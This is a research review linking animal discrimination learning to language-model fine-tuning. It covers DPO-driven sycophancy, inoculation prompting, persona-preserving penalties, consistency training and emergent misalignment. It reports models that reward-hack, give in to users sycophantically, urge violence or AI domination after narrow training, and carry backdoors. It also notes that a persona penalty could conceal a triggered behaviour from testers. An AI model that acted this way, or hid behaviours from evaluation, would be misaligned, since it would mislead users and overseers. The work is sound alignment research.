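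Later work only partly supported Terrace. Rilling showed in a series of experiments that the side effects can also follow errorless training, though they may be weaker. Hearst (1971) trained pigeons for 64 sessions and found that their high response rates at S+ lasted throughout, contrary to Terrace's prediction. Marsh and Johnson found that birds trained without errors were very slow to adjust when the experimenters switched which cue earned food.

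Error correction also gives a reason to expect some peak shift after errorless training, and it explains a smaller shift more easily than no shift. However gradually the trainer introduces S−, the bird ends up responding fully to S+ and not at all to a similar color, and the stimulus elements that let it do so are still the ones farther from S−.

Supervised fine-tuning resembles errorless training in that the model sees a serious reply to a request for a memorial speech without first writing a joke and losing reward for it. The later pigeon results make it seem unlikely that errors alone cause the side effects, so developers may not avoid them by using demonstrations for every S−.

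### Peaks, thresholds and rules

Stronger responding beyond S+ isn't enough to show a peak shift. A learner could also have put the boundary between responding and not responding in the wrong place, or could have learned a rule such as "the more dangerous the request, the more certain the refusal". Suppose we train a model to refuse a moderately dangerous request (S+) and to answer a harmless one that resembles it (S−). These invented refusal rates show how the three outcomes differ:

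| Pattern | S− | S+ | Slightly more dangerous | Far more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | 0% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| Rule | 5% | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Peak shift | 5% | 60% | 85% | 30% |

A test that stopped at the third request would not distinguish a misplaced threshold from a true peak shift. The difference matters because a misplaced threshold mainly lets borderline requests through, while a peak shift would let through the most extreme ones, which look least like the training examples.

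People produce all three patterns. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 volunteers to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, then tested them on a wider range of colors. At first, accuracy was highest a few steps beyond the training colors and somewhat lower at the extremes. As the test went on, accuracy rose at the extremes until it was highest there. A second experiment linked this change to people who had been unable to describe the difference between the training colors. They seem to have generalized by similarity until the wider range of colors made the rule obvious.

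Lee and Livesey disrupted a rule that people had already learned. Their volunteers sorted patterns of colored circles that differed in both hue and size. The rule each person had learned, such as "bluer circles belong on the right", worked throughout the test for one group but helped on only half the trials for the other. The first group's accuracy kept rising toward the extremes, while the second group showed a peak shift. To check that the first group was using a rule, the researchers asked how typical each pattern was of its category, because similarity alone can't explain why people correctly sort a pattern they judge to be untypical.

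A group average can even show a peak shift that hardly anyone in the group has. In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization* (Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues, 2024), volunteers learned that one blue-green rectangle predicted an imaginary electric shock and another didn't. A statistical model classed 69 of the 157 people analyzed as following a rule, 69 as going by similarity and 19 as guessing. The rule group expected a shock most at the far end of the color range, and the similarity group expected it most near S+. Averaging the two groups puts the apparent peak between them. This average peak shifted less when S− was closer to S+, the opposite of Hanson's result.

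Some peaks also shift toward S−, the opposite of what Spence's theory predicts. Adaptation-level theory allows for this because it assumes that the learner compares each cue with the average of all the cues it has met. Suppose S+ is number 2 in a series of 11 brightness levels and S− is number 4. The average is 3, so the learner responds to lights one step below the average. When the test adds many brighter lights, the average rises, and the peak moves with it toward S−. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports that Thomas and colleagues found such a shift in 1991, and that Bizo and McMahon found one in 2007 with durations, though it was much smaller than the theory predicted.

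The experiments in *A step to the left and a jump to the right* are harder to interpret. With S+ at number 10 of 11 and S− at number 8, the volunteers' average response was 9.09. The study counts this as a shift toward S−, but only one test cue was above 10, so the average would fall below 10 even if responding were centered there. In a second experiment, the peak shift disappeared when volunteers were told to think of tilted lines as the hands of a clock, which turned points on a scale into separate categories. This result has clearer implications for language, because most cues in a prompt are words, which may work more like the clock hands than like wavelengths.

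### How preference pairs can overshoot

Preference optimization trains a model on the differences between better and worse replies, so it is a natural place to look for overshooting. Some developers make preference pairs without a judge by having a large model write every better reply and a small model write every worse one. The student then learns from the difference in quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the student also learns from an unintended difference between the replies.

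The researchers mainly studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit a mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

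In nearly half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the better reply and Qwen3-0.6B the worse one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test, yet the pairs contained no open sycophancy. Only 11 pairs, about 0.004% of the data set, involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving in to a false correction. The better replies endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the worse ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, based on the model's activations, did not reduce the sycophancy.

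The researchers then trained 15 students, each with a different pair of teachers. A student's sycophancy rose with the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' sycophancy rates, which accounted for 76% of the variation between students. The student gave in 12% of the time before training and 35% after training with the original Qwen teachers. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the student gave in only 0.6% of the time.

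The DPO formula shows why learning from a ratio can overshoot. If one teacher writes all the better replies and another all the worse ones, the ideal student multiplies its original odds of a behavior by the ratio of the better teacher's odds to the worse teacher's, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the student gives in 12% of the time, the better teacher 20% and the worse one 10%. The teachers' odds are 0.25 and 0.11, a ratio of 2.25. With β at 1, the student's odds rise from 0.136 to 0.307, or a rate of 23%. With β at 0.5, the rate is 41%. The student passes the better teacher in both cases because the ratio reflects the difference between the teachers and doesn't cap the student at the better teacher's rate. A student trained to imitate the better teacher would approach 20% and stay there.

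In the example, the training prompts directly bring out sycophancy, whereas in the real data it was spread invisibly over many ordinary replies. The comparison between methods still supports the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on the better replies alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast better and worse replies raised it at least as much as DPO.

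The student moves away from the worse teacher somewhat as a pigeon's peak moves away from S−, and Hawkes and colleagues' work with pigeons shows that the worse option need not be a bad one. But peak shift changes which cue most strongly produces the same response, whereas DPO changes the replies to the same prompts. The DPO experiment also doesn't test whether any student overshot by becoming more sycophantic than its better teacher.

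The users in this test were never right, so, like Pandey's agreement rates, it can't detect overcorrection. The 0.6% rate therefore doesn't show that reversing the labels produced good judgment. For developers who only want to avoid the problem, the study suggests choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge pick replies from a large pool of models.

### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

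A measure that can fall below zero makes overcorrection easier to see. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, ask a model a yes-or-no question twice, once with a remark that suggests the answer is yes and once with a remark that suggests no. The remarks contain no evidence. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no) ]

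If a model answers yes to 60% of the questions in the first case and 30% in the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the remarks made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to go against them.

On 500 debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, five of the six models had positive average scores, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06. When the user sounded certain, Haiku's score was −0.35, so it answered yes more than twice as often when the user insisted on no as when the user insisted on yes. It was already overcorrecting before anyone told it to resist the user's opinion.

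Bhalla and Gligorić then instructed the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence their answers. The instruction reduced some models' scores but increased Llama 4 Scout's, and it made Claude Haiku disagree with users more. Their account of Claude Opus 4.6 is inconsistent. In the results, they report that its score moved toward zero without reaching it, but in the discussion they list it among the models that overcorrected.

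A more detailed prompt worked better. It gave ten worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite or nothing at all. With users who sounded certain, this lowered Claude Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku's average fell from −0.06 to about −0.23. Almost all of that drop came from users who sounded less than certain, because its score with users who sounded certain was already about that low.

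These results come from prompting, not training. The models' weights didn't change, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a pigeon's history of rewards at S+ and S−. The experiment does show that the same correction can be too weak for one model and too strong for another, depending on where each starts. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest fine-tuning on their paired remarks as a next step. Scoring the models afterward would show whether training moves the score close to zero or past it.

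### A graded test for language models

No one appears to have published a direct test of peak shift in a fine-tuned language model. Evidence that a model disagrees too much doesn't test for it, because that evidence usually comes from a few kinds of prompt that don't form a scale. For example, Tülu 3 denied real inventions because true and false claims shared the same question form, so there was no peak that could have shifted.

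To first order, a training step that makes jokes more likely at S+ and less likely at S− changes their likelihood at any other prompt in a way that depends on that prompt's similarity to S+ minus its similarity to S−. If similarity falls off smoothly in both directions, this is the same subtraction Spence described, and the peak should shift. But if the model represents the user's playfulness as a single number, and training changes only the weight on that number, jokes keep becoming more likely as playfulness increases, just as responses keep rising in people who follow a rule.

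A test could use 11 levels of playfulness in messages about the same event, such as a birthday cake that collapsed. At level 1 the user is in tears, and at level 11 the user is clowning about it. Each level would need many wordings, which independent readers would put in order. The experimenters would then fine-tune copies of one model, giving each the same number of joking replies at level 6 and the same total amount of training:

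| Joking replies | Serious replies | Peak if the model behaves like Hanson's pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Level 6 | None | 6 |
| Level 6 | Level 5 | Above 6, then a decline |
| Level 6 | Level 3 | Slightly above 6, then a decline |
| Level 6 | Level 7 | Below 6, then a decline |
| Level 6 | Levels 5 and 7 | 6 |

The first model is the control. If it jokes equally at all levels, it has no peak to shift, and the experimenters need another scale. Its gradient also shows which levels the model treats as similar, much as the typicality ratings did for Lee and Livesey's volunteers.

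The fourth model provides the most convincing test. Most chatbots probably joke more with playful users even before this training, so a peak above level 6 could reflect that earlier tendency. A peak at level 4 or 5 would mean the model jokes most with users who are slightly more upset than those it was trained to joke with, which neither the earlier tendency nor a rule about playfulness would produce. For the other models, the experimenters should measure how much training changed the log-odds of a joke, not just the final rate. They should also stop training while the model still jokes in only about half its replies at level 6, because if that rate were close to 100%, no other level could be much higher.

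The last model is a test of a possible remedy. *When time matters* describes experiments with people in which an S− on each side of S+ produced no peak shift, as Spence's theory predicts when the two inhibitory curves balance. In an experiment in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1962), the peak returned to S+ when simple discrimination training was followed by continued exposure to many S− values. The experimenters could add serious replies at several levels on both sides of level 6, then check that the language model still jokes at level 6. They would have to plot each training run and each set of wordings separately, because averaging rule-like and similarity-like results could produce a peak that appears in none of them.

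## Limiting spread without contrast examples

Writing contrast examples requires knowing where a behavior would be wrong. Two other approaches require less of that knowledge. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes it before the model is deployed. Persona-preserving regularization trains the behavior as usual but penalizes any change in the model's replies in another context. Both can tie a behavior more closely to its training context, but then a tester who never reproduces that context won't see the behavior.

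### Asking for the unwanted trait

Replies in training data often demonstrate both a useful behavior and a harmful one. Inoculation prompting keeps the replies unchanged but changes each prompt to ask for the harmful behavior. Two research groups worked on the method at the same time, and both titled their 2025 papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems whose answers they had rewritten in all-caps Spanish. The model then answered ordinary chat requests in all-caps Spanish too. Next, they trained a fresh copy with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and tested it without that prompt. This copy almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, though less than the first copy did. Training with a prompt that asked for capitals instead removed the capitals and left the Spanish.

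They also used the method against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow narrow training. They trained GPT-4.1 on three data sets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Each data set made the model give some malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced such answers in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code or professed odd tastes when tested without the prompt, so the method limited the side effect without removing the behavior in the data. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reduction in three smaller models, from about 7% misaligned answers to 0.2–0.3%.

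Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other kinds of flawed data. In one, every solution to a programming problem was hard-coded to pass the single test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts requested code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. In another, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, so ambiance became an accidental cue. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. A trainer who has spotted an accidental cue but can't rebalance the data could try naming it in the training prompts.

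The third data set taught sycophancy through greatest-common-divisor problems that users always solved correctly, with replies that praised them. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but not agreement with wrong answers, so the method seems to act on quite specific traits.

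Even when inoculation reduces agreement, it may not teach the model to correct a mistake. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports tests on a version of the same arithmetic task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false answer and gave the right one. This is unsurprising if the training data contains no corrections. Pandey's balanced preference pairs show the model what to do instead of agreeing, while inoculation only removes a reason to agree.

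The trainers also have to know what the unwanted trait is. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt didn't mention goblins, and OpenAI couldn't have named them before noticing them. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general instructions have worked well at Anthropic in reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues' prompt about malice is an exception.

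### Why the instruction makes a difference

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. With "You always speak in Spanish" in its context, a model already gives Spanish replies a high probability, so training has little to correct and puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

This resembles blocking, in which Kamin's rats learned almost nothing about a light because a noise already predicted the shock. Here the instruction corresponds to the noise, and the cues shared by all contexts correspond to the light. Suppose the instruction starts with a strength of 0.9 for producing Spanish, out of a maximum of 1, and the shared cues start at 0. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the surprise on the first example is only 0.1. If the instruction and the shared cues are equally salient, each eventually gains half of that, so the shared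 cues finish at 0.05. Without the instruction, they would finish at 1.

Tan and colleagues ran something close to a blocking experiment. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob" and in capitals under "You are Alice", then trained it on capitalized Spanish under one of these prompts. "You are Bob" limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although the name had no connection with Spanish before the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, for unknown reasons.

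Blocking also predicts that the instructions that bring out the trait most strongly before training will work best. Wichers and colleagues measured this for many candidate instructions and found correlations with later success of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet instructions to cheat still protected it much better than unrelated ones did. Blocking can't explain this result, because a cue with no initial strength can't block anything. But if the cue's meaning fits the trait, it could still gain strength faster than the shared cues and so overshadow them.

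In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project gives another explanation, that the instruction may lead the model to expect worse behavior than the data contains, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. The Rescorla–Wagner rule allows for this too. If the instruction started at 1.2, the surprise would be −0.2, and the shared cues would end slightly below zero.

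### Prompts that have nothing to do with the trait

Even a meaningless cue can cause overshadowing. If every training example begins with the same sentence, that sentence may take some control of whatever the examples teach. Removing it before the test would then weaken all the learned traits, including the wanted ones. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. A trait is conditionalized on a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it appears much more when the pattern is present than across a varied set of prompts without it.

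They rebuilt seven setups from the two inoculation papers. Besides inoculation prompts, they trained models with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise or a claim that the model is a perfume designer named Elizabeth. They also replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings, often thousands. The table gives their ratings of the evidence for three effects.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation suppresses wanted and unwanted traits | Rewording restores traits |
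|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Opposite effect | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hard-coded Python solutions | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic but persuasive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

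Rewording the inoculation prompt worked best with two pairs of styles. In one pair, the researchers wanted the model to learn to write in French but not in capital letters. A single prompt almost eliminated both, while using many rewordings brought back the French and kept the capitals suppressed. More often, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it undid the entire reduction in emergent misalignment.

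The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce both outcomes. An inoculation prompt starts with some strength for the trait it names but none for the wanted trait, where it acts like any other fixed sentence. The next table shows how strong each trait would be after training if the prompt were removed. It assumes that all cues are equally salient. The last column also assumes that the prompt is reworded in so many ways that no single wording gains much strength.

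| Trait, with the prompt's initial strength for it | No added prompt | One fixed prompt | Many rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted trait, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Unwanted trait, 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unwanted trait, 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

When the prompt strongly brings out the unwanted trait, varying the prompt's wording restores the wanted trait with little loss of suppression. When the prompt brings out the unwanted trait only weakly, much of the suppression comes from the fixed wording and is lost when the wording varies. Real rewordings share a meaning, which could itself gain strength as a cue, so the results should fall between the last two columns.

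The rule doesn't explain why irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more to ordinary chat requests in the Spanish and capitals setup, and Riché and Warncke found no reason for it. Each of their measurements comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also used models weaker than GPT-4.1.

Other results suggest that conditionalization is only part of the explanation. In Tan and colleagues' insecure code experiment, a placebo prompt worded much like an effective one, but without the mention of errors in the code, didn't reduce emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts naming the trait worked better than placebos, and that some protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing. If the behavior had only become conditional on the prompt, it should have returned in full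 when the prompt was there. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* concludes that when the method works well, most of its effect is genuine inoculation.

If a test shows less of the unwanted trait, a trainer still can't tell whether the model learned selectively or learned everything only under the training prompt. This uncertainty matters most for the wanted trait. Measuring that trait without the prompt, and training another copy with an irrelevant prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations.

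### Holding the default persona fixed

If, as Zhao and colleagues propose, training spreads a behavior by changing the default persona, a penalty on such changes should confine it. Their persona-preserving regularization minimizes

L = L_task + E_x [ D_KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x) ) ]

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss under the training prompt. In the second term, f is the model in training, f₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and x is a request with no system prompt. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions on x, and E_x averages it over many requests. The ordinary KL penalty in reinforcement learning makes a similar comparison under the training prompt, so it limits the change that training is meant to produce. The new penalty applies only to requests without a system prompt, so the model can still change under the training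 prompt.

They also tried a simpler version called replay, which trains the model on the task data mixed with its own earlier replies to requests without a system prompt. This is discrimination training with the default context as S−, but the requests can be about anything, so nobody has to work out where goblins would be out of place.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with the behavior under that prompt, followed by the average percentage under other prompts.

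| Model and behavior | No penalty | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0, 39.4 | 61.0, 4.5 | 62.7, 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1, 50.5 | 64.0, 6.1 | 64.7, 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0, 69.5 | 74.2, 10.7 | 85.1, 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9, 87.1 | 86.7, 24.5 | 86.7, 25.0 |

Goblins appeared about one-ninth as often under Qwen's other prompts, but no less often under the training prompt. The KL penalty applied in only one context, but its effect extended to many that weren't in the training data. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this when a trainer presents the shared cues alone and withholds reward. The transfer was incomplete, since Llama still hacked about a quarter of the time under other prompts. Replay did about as well as the KL penalty in every row.

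The boundary depends on whether one bland sentence is present, which few trainers would want in practice. A company that taught a model to joke under one system prompt would probably still want jokes when a customer reworded that prompt. A boundary between system prompts also doesn't suit refusal, because harmful and harmless requests arrive in the same context. To hold refusals fixed for harmless requests about dangerous subjects, trainers would have to choose those requests, as López-Ávila and colleagues chose their political prompts, and the chosen requests would be contrast examples.

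### Suppression in the training context

In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the direction of the divergence and calculated it on replies the current model writes without a system prompt. The reversed divergence heavily penalizes replies the original model would rarely give, such as a newly discovered exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt describing a programmer, using the faulty programming grader that accepts empty tests. The table gives the percentages of correct solutions and hacks under the training prompt and with no system prompt.

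| Training | Correct, training prompt | Hacks, training prompt | Correct, no system prompt | Hacks, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| With ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| With inoculation prompt | 39.1 | 42.7 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| With persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 | 45.1 | 0.0 |

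The penalty reduced hacking under the training prompt from 49.8% to 0.2%. That is a good result for a developer who never wanted hacking, but it doesn't show that the penalty made hacking more specific to that prompt. Narrowness after training is close to zero because the behavior is nearly gone everywhere. Only the supervised experiments show that the penalty can confine a behavior to the contexts where trainers want it and keep it strong there.

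Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model learns the behavior. Each demonstration of hacking directly teaches the model to hack, and a penalty in another context doesn't prevent that. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a hack by chance before the grader can reward it. If the penalty makes hacks rarer in every context, the model may never produce one for the grader to reward. The same could happen to a behavior the trainers want if the original model rarely shows it.

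The ordinary KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but the model kept less of its improvement at programming. The accuracy gaps were small, 3.5 points under the training prompt and 3.1 without a system prompt, and results varied by a few points between runs. Inoculation prompting left hacking at 42.7% under the training prompt. Its result without a system prompt varied especially widely, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

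*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several defenses that developers can apply during fine-tuning. A KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by about 95%, but it kept the model from learning tasks whose logic differed greatly from the original model's usual behavior. The paper rates mixing in carefully selected safety examples as the best defense. This takes more preparation but doesn't penalize every departure from the original model.

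Penalties and added examples apply to whole replies, but the unwanted lesson may come from only some of their tokens. *TAME* (2026) describes a method for estimating which tokens in the training replies carry the signal for emergent misalignment and masking them. Zhao and colleagues' patching experiments suggest another target, the markers that open the assistant's turn. A future method might protect the model's processing of those markers without a separate set of requests.

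### Behaviors that hide from tests

A confined behavior causes less trouble in ordinary use, but it is also harder to find. Zhao and colleagues used their penalty on models with backdoors, which are behaviors tied to a secret trigger. Across four types of trigger, the penalty reduced misbehavior when the trigger was absent and left it about as common when the trigger was present. Someone could therefore use the penalty to hide a behavior.

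*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can also create hidden behaviors by accident. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. On the usual test questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. Models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The system prompt resembled the context in which the model had seen insecure code, though it asked for nothing harmful.

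Close contrasts didn't prevent this. In another experiment, recipes for fish dishes contained poison and recipes for other dishes didn't, which amounts to discrimination training with fish as the S+. A model trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Those answers weren't limited to food, because the model had learned a broad change in character that it associated with the sea.

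An inoculation prompt can become a particularly strong trigger for the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues used a data set in which 90 questions in an unusual format had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when asked in that format. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models when they were tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many replies.

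A different inoculation prompt for the same data worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back. The wording therefore matters a great deal, but its effects are hard to predict. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will act as triggers. A prompt is more likely to be a trigger when it produces activations like those the inoculation prompt produced. This fits the results on persona distance.

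Dubiński and colleagues note that these methods often remove misalignment in ordinary contexts and can also make it rarer when the trigger is present, so misalignment that stays hidden until triggered isn't always worse than open misalignment. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from another model's replies and 11.6% when it learned from its own. Learning from its own replies also removed the effect of prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training replies reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation for each false answer.

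These differences may help explain why Anthropic has had better results. It used reinforcement learning on the model's own replies and reasoning, and inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. But Anthropic tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the results don't show how strongly the prompt acts as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so that question remains open for reinforcement learning.

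*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tries to remove the trigger altogether by replacing the instruction during training with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer deletes before deployment. Users can't restore the deleted weights, whereas they could type a sentence that resembles an instruction. For models already trained under a fixed prompt, testers should use prompts that resemble the training data in format and subject, as well as the usual neutral questions. Outside testers who don't know what the training data looked like would have to search for triggers, as Murray and colleagues' tool does.

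### Training for sameness

Consistency training has the opposite aim. It tries to make a model behave alike across related inputs, and so leaves no special context in which a behavior could hide. In its general form, it minimizes

E [ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's reply or internal state, and d measures the difference between the two results, so no one has to write a correct answer.

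Suppose a user says that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14. One version of the method removes the user's guess, samples the model's answer to the plain problem, and trains the model to give the same answer when the guess is present. If the plain answer is 7, the model learns to ignore the guess. Another version trains the model to produce matching activations on the two prompts instead of matching replies.

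In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned models to have a fault and then applied these two versions. The table gives the average change in the rate of the fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | Matching replies | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on an accidental cue | −13.2 | +9.5 |
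| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The method copies the model's behavior on the plain prompt, so the result depends on how good that behavior is. The sycophantic models were often sycophantic on plain prompts too, and training then spread this behavior to the other prompts. Models without such a fault can answer plain prompts well, which may be why earlier work found that the same technique reduced sycophancy. Across all the consistency methods in the study, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

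The researchers also suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens unstable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The reply distributions of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the demand for consistency can't be the whole explanation, because retraining models on their own most likely replies, without comparing or selecting any, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

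The benefits did not extend to every kind of safety either. On a separate test of harmful requests, the models' average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only for reward hacking would have counted many of those runs as improvements.

Consistency training suits behaviors that shouldn't depend on context, such as whether the model accepts a false sum. Even then, the developer has to make sure the model's answer to the plain prompt is right before training it to repeat that answer in other contexts. For behaviors that should depend on context, choosing which differences the model should ignore is as important as choosing the contrast examples. For example, training a chatbot to give matching replies to playful and serious versions of the same request would teach it to ignore the user's tone.

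## Where the comparison with animal learning breaks down

Without a direct test, anyone who expects peak shift in a fine-tuned language model is relying on an argument from animals. Much of the advice about choosing contrast examples relies on it too. The argument has three steps:

1. Animals and language models both learn by correcting errors.
2. Both respond to a new situation much as they learned to respond to similar ones.
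3. Training that narrows a response in animals should therefore narrow it in language models.

The refusal experiments support the conclusion for contrast examples, whether or not the premises hold. In cases nobody has tested, the prediction depends on the premises, and both premises have problems.

### Old bird names and insecure code

The clearest counterexamples are cases where a behavior spreads to prompts that bear little resemblance to the training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a name that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then acted in other ways as if it were the 19th century, answering that the United States has 38 states and citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

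A question about the number of states has almost nothing in common with a request for a bird, but someone who used those bird names would probably also have counted 38 states. The behavior spread according to what such a speaker would say, rather than how closely a prompt resembled the training prompts.

Another of their models learned the benevolent goals of the robot in the later Terminator films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place and the robot is a killer, the model adopted malevolent goals. The training data never mentioned that year. A generalization gradient can predict that a response will weaken as the cue changes, but not that it will turn into its opposite.

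Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of this kind. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. On a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including advice to hire a hitman and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

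Two comparisons suggest that the effect depended on what the code implied about its author. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The effect also appeared in a model with no assistant training, so it can't just be a loss of earlier safety training.

Resemblance to the training data still mattered. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to continue number sequences with numbers such as 666 and 911. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions most often when those questions were formatted like the number tasks.

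### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text, a language model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds talk. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues call the default persona. Training the model to give reply y to prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x, so we can predict the effect of the training by asking what that character is like.

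There is some evidence for this inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that became more active after training caused emergent misalignment. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how often the model misbehaved. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

The account still has to explain why the model doesn't become a character who is old-fashioned only about birds, which would fit the training data just as well. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest thinking of fine-tuning as rough Bayesian inference:

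P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

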